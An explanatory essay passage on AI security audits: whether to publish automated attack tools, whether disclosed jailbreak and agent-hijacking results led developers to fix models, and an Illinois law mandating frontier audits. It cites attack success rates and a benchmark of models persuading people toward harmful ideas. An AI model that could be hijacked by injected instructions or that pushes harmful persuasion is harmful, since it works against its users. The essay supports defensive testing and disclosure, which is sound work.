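On balance, the case for releasing search software and test environments is good, especially when the attack goals are harmless and similar tools are already public. The case is much weaker for releasing working attacks on strong, unpatched models, because these are the most likely to work on other systems. FAR.AI made a similar distinction. It removed operational details from its public report, gave the developers a full version before publication, and offers that version to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers on request.

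A developer could also let outsiders use a private attacker without handing it over. OpenAI could run GPT-Red against an auditor's test copy of the invoice assistant and report how often it succeeded. The auditor would have to trust OpenAI to run the test honestly, which would be awkward if the assistant used a competitor's model. A government institute might be a better host for the attacker.

### Do published results lead to repairs?

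There is some evidence that outside audits lead to fixes, mostly from the testers themselves. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI post that also announces more than $30 million in new funding, credits the group's disclosures with fixes by OpenAI and Google. One disclosure concerned a benchmark that measures whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI's follow-up on newer models, reports that GPT and Claude had improved but Gemini had become worse. Google's fix apparently didn't carry over to its later models, and nobody outside the company would have known without the second test.

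For hijacking, it is harder to tell whether outside audits led developers to improve their defenses. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded in 91.4% of cases against Grok 4.5 and 33.3% against Grok 4.7. Both developers clearly made progress, but outside testing may not have been the reason. Google was already training its models against injections before the contest.

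To show that an audit caused a repair, the auditor would need to record when they reported the flaw, what the developer changed, and how the next version performed against the original attack and reworded ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish time-to-fix figures, which would supply part of that record.

### What the law requires

The law has only begun to require outside audits. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law of its kind.

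This could give auditors steady work and better access to the companies that train the models. It would help the bookkeeper less. The small company that makes her invoice assistant isn't a large frontier developer, so nobody has to audit the product as a whole, including its payment rules and how it reads email. A yearly audit would also come too late for many changes, since a developer may release several models between audits.

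Buyers can demand more than the law requires. FAR.AI suggests that governments make its minimum standard for safeguards a condition of public contracts. The standard covers jailbreaks, so a buyer of agents would need a similar requirement for hijacking that includes a new test after every major update. A small firm has little power to insist on this, but a bank or an accounting body that recommends software to thousands of small firms could do so.
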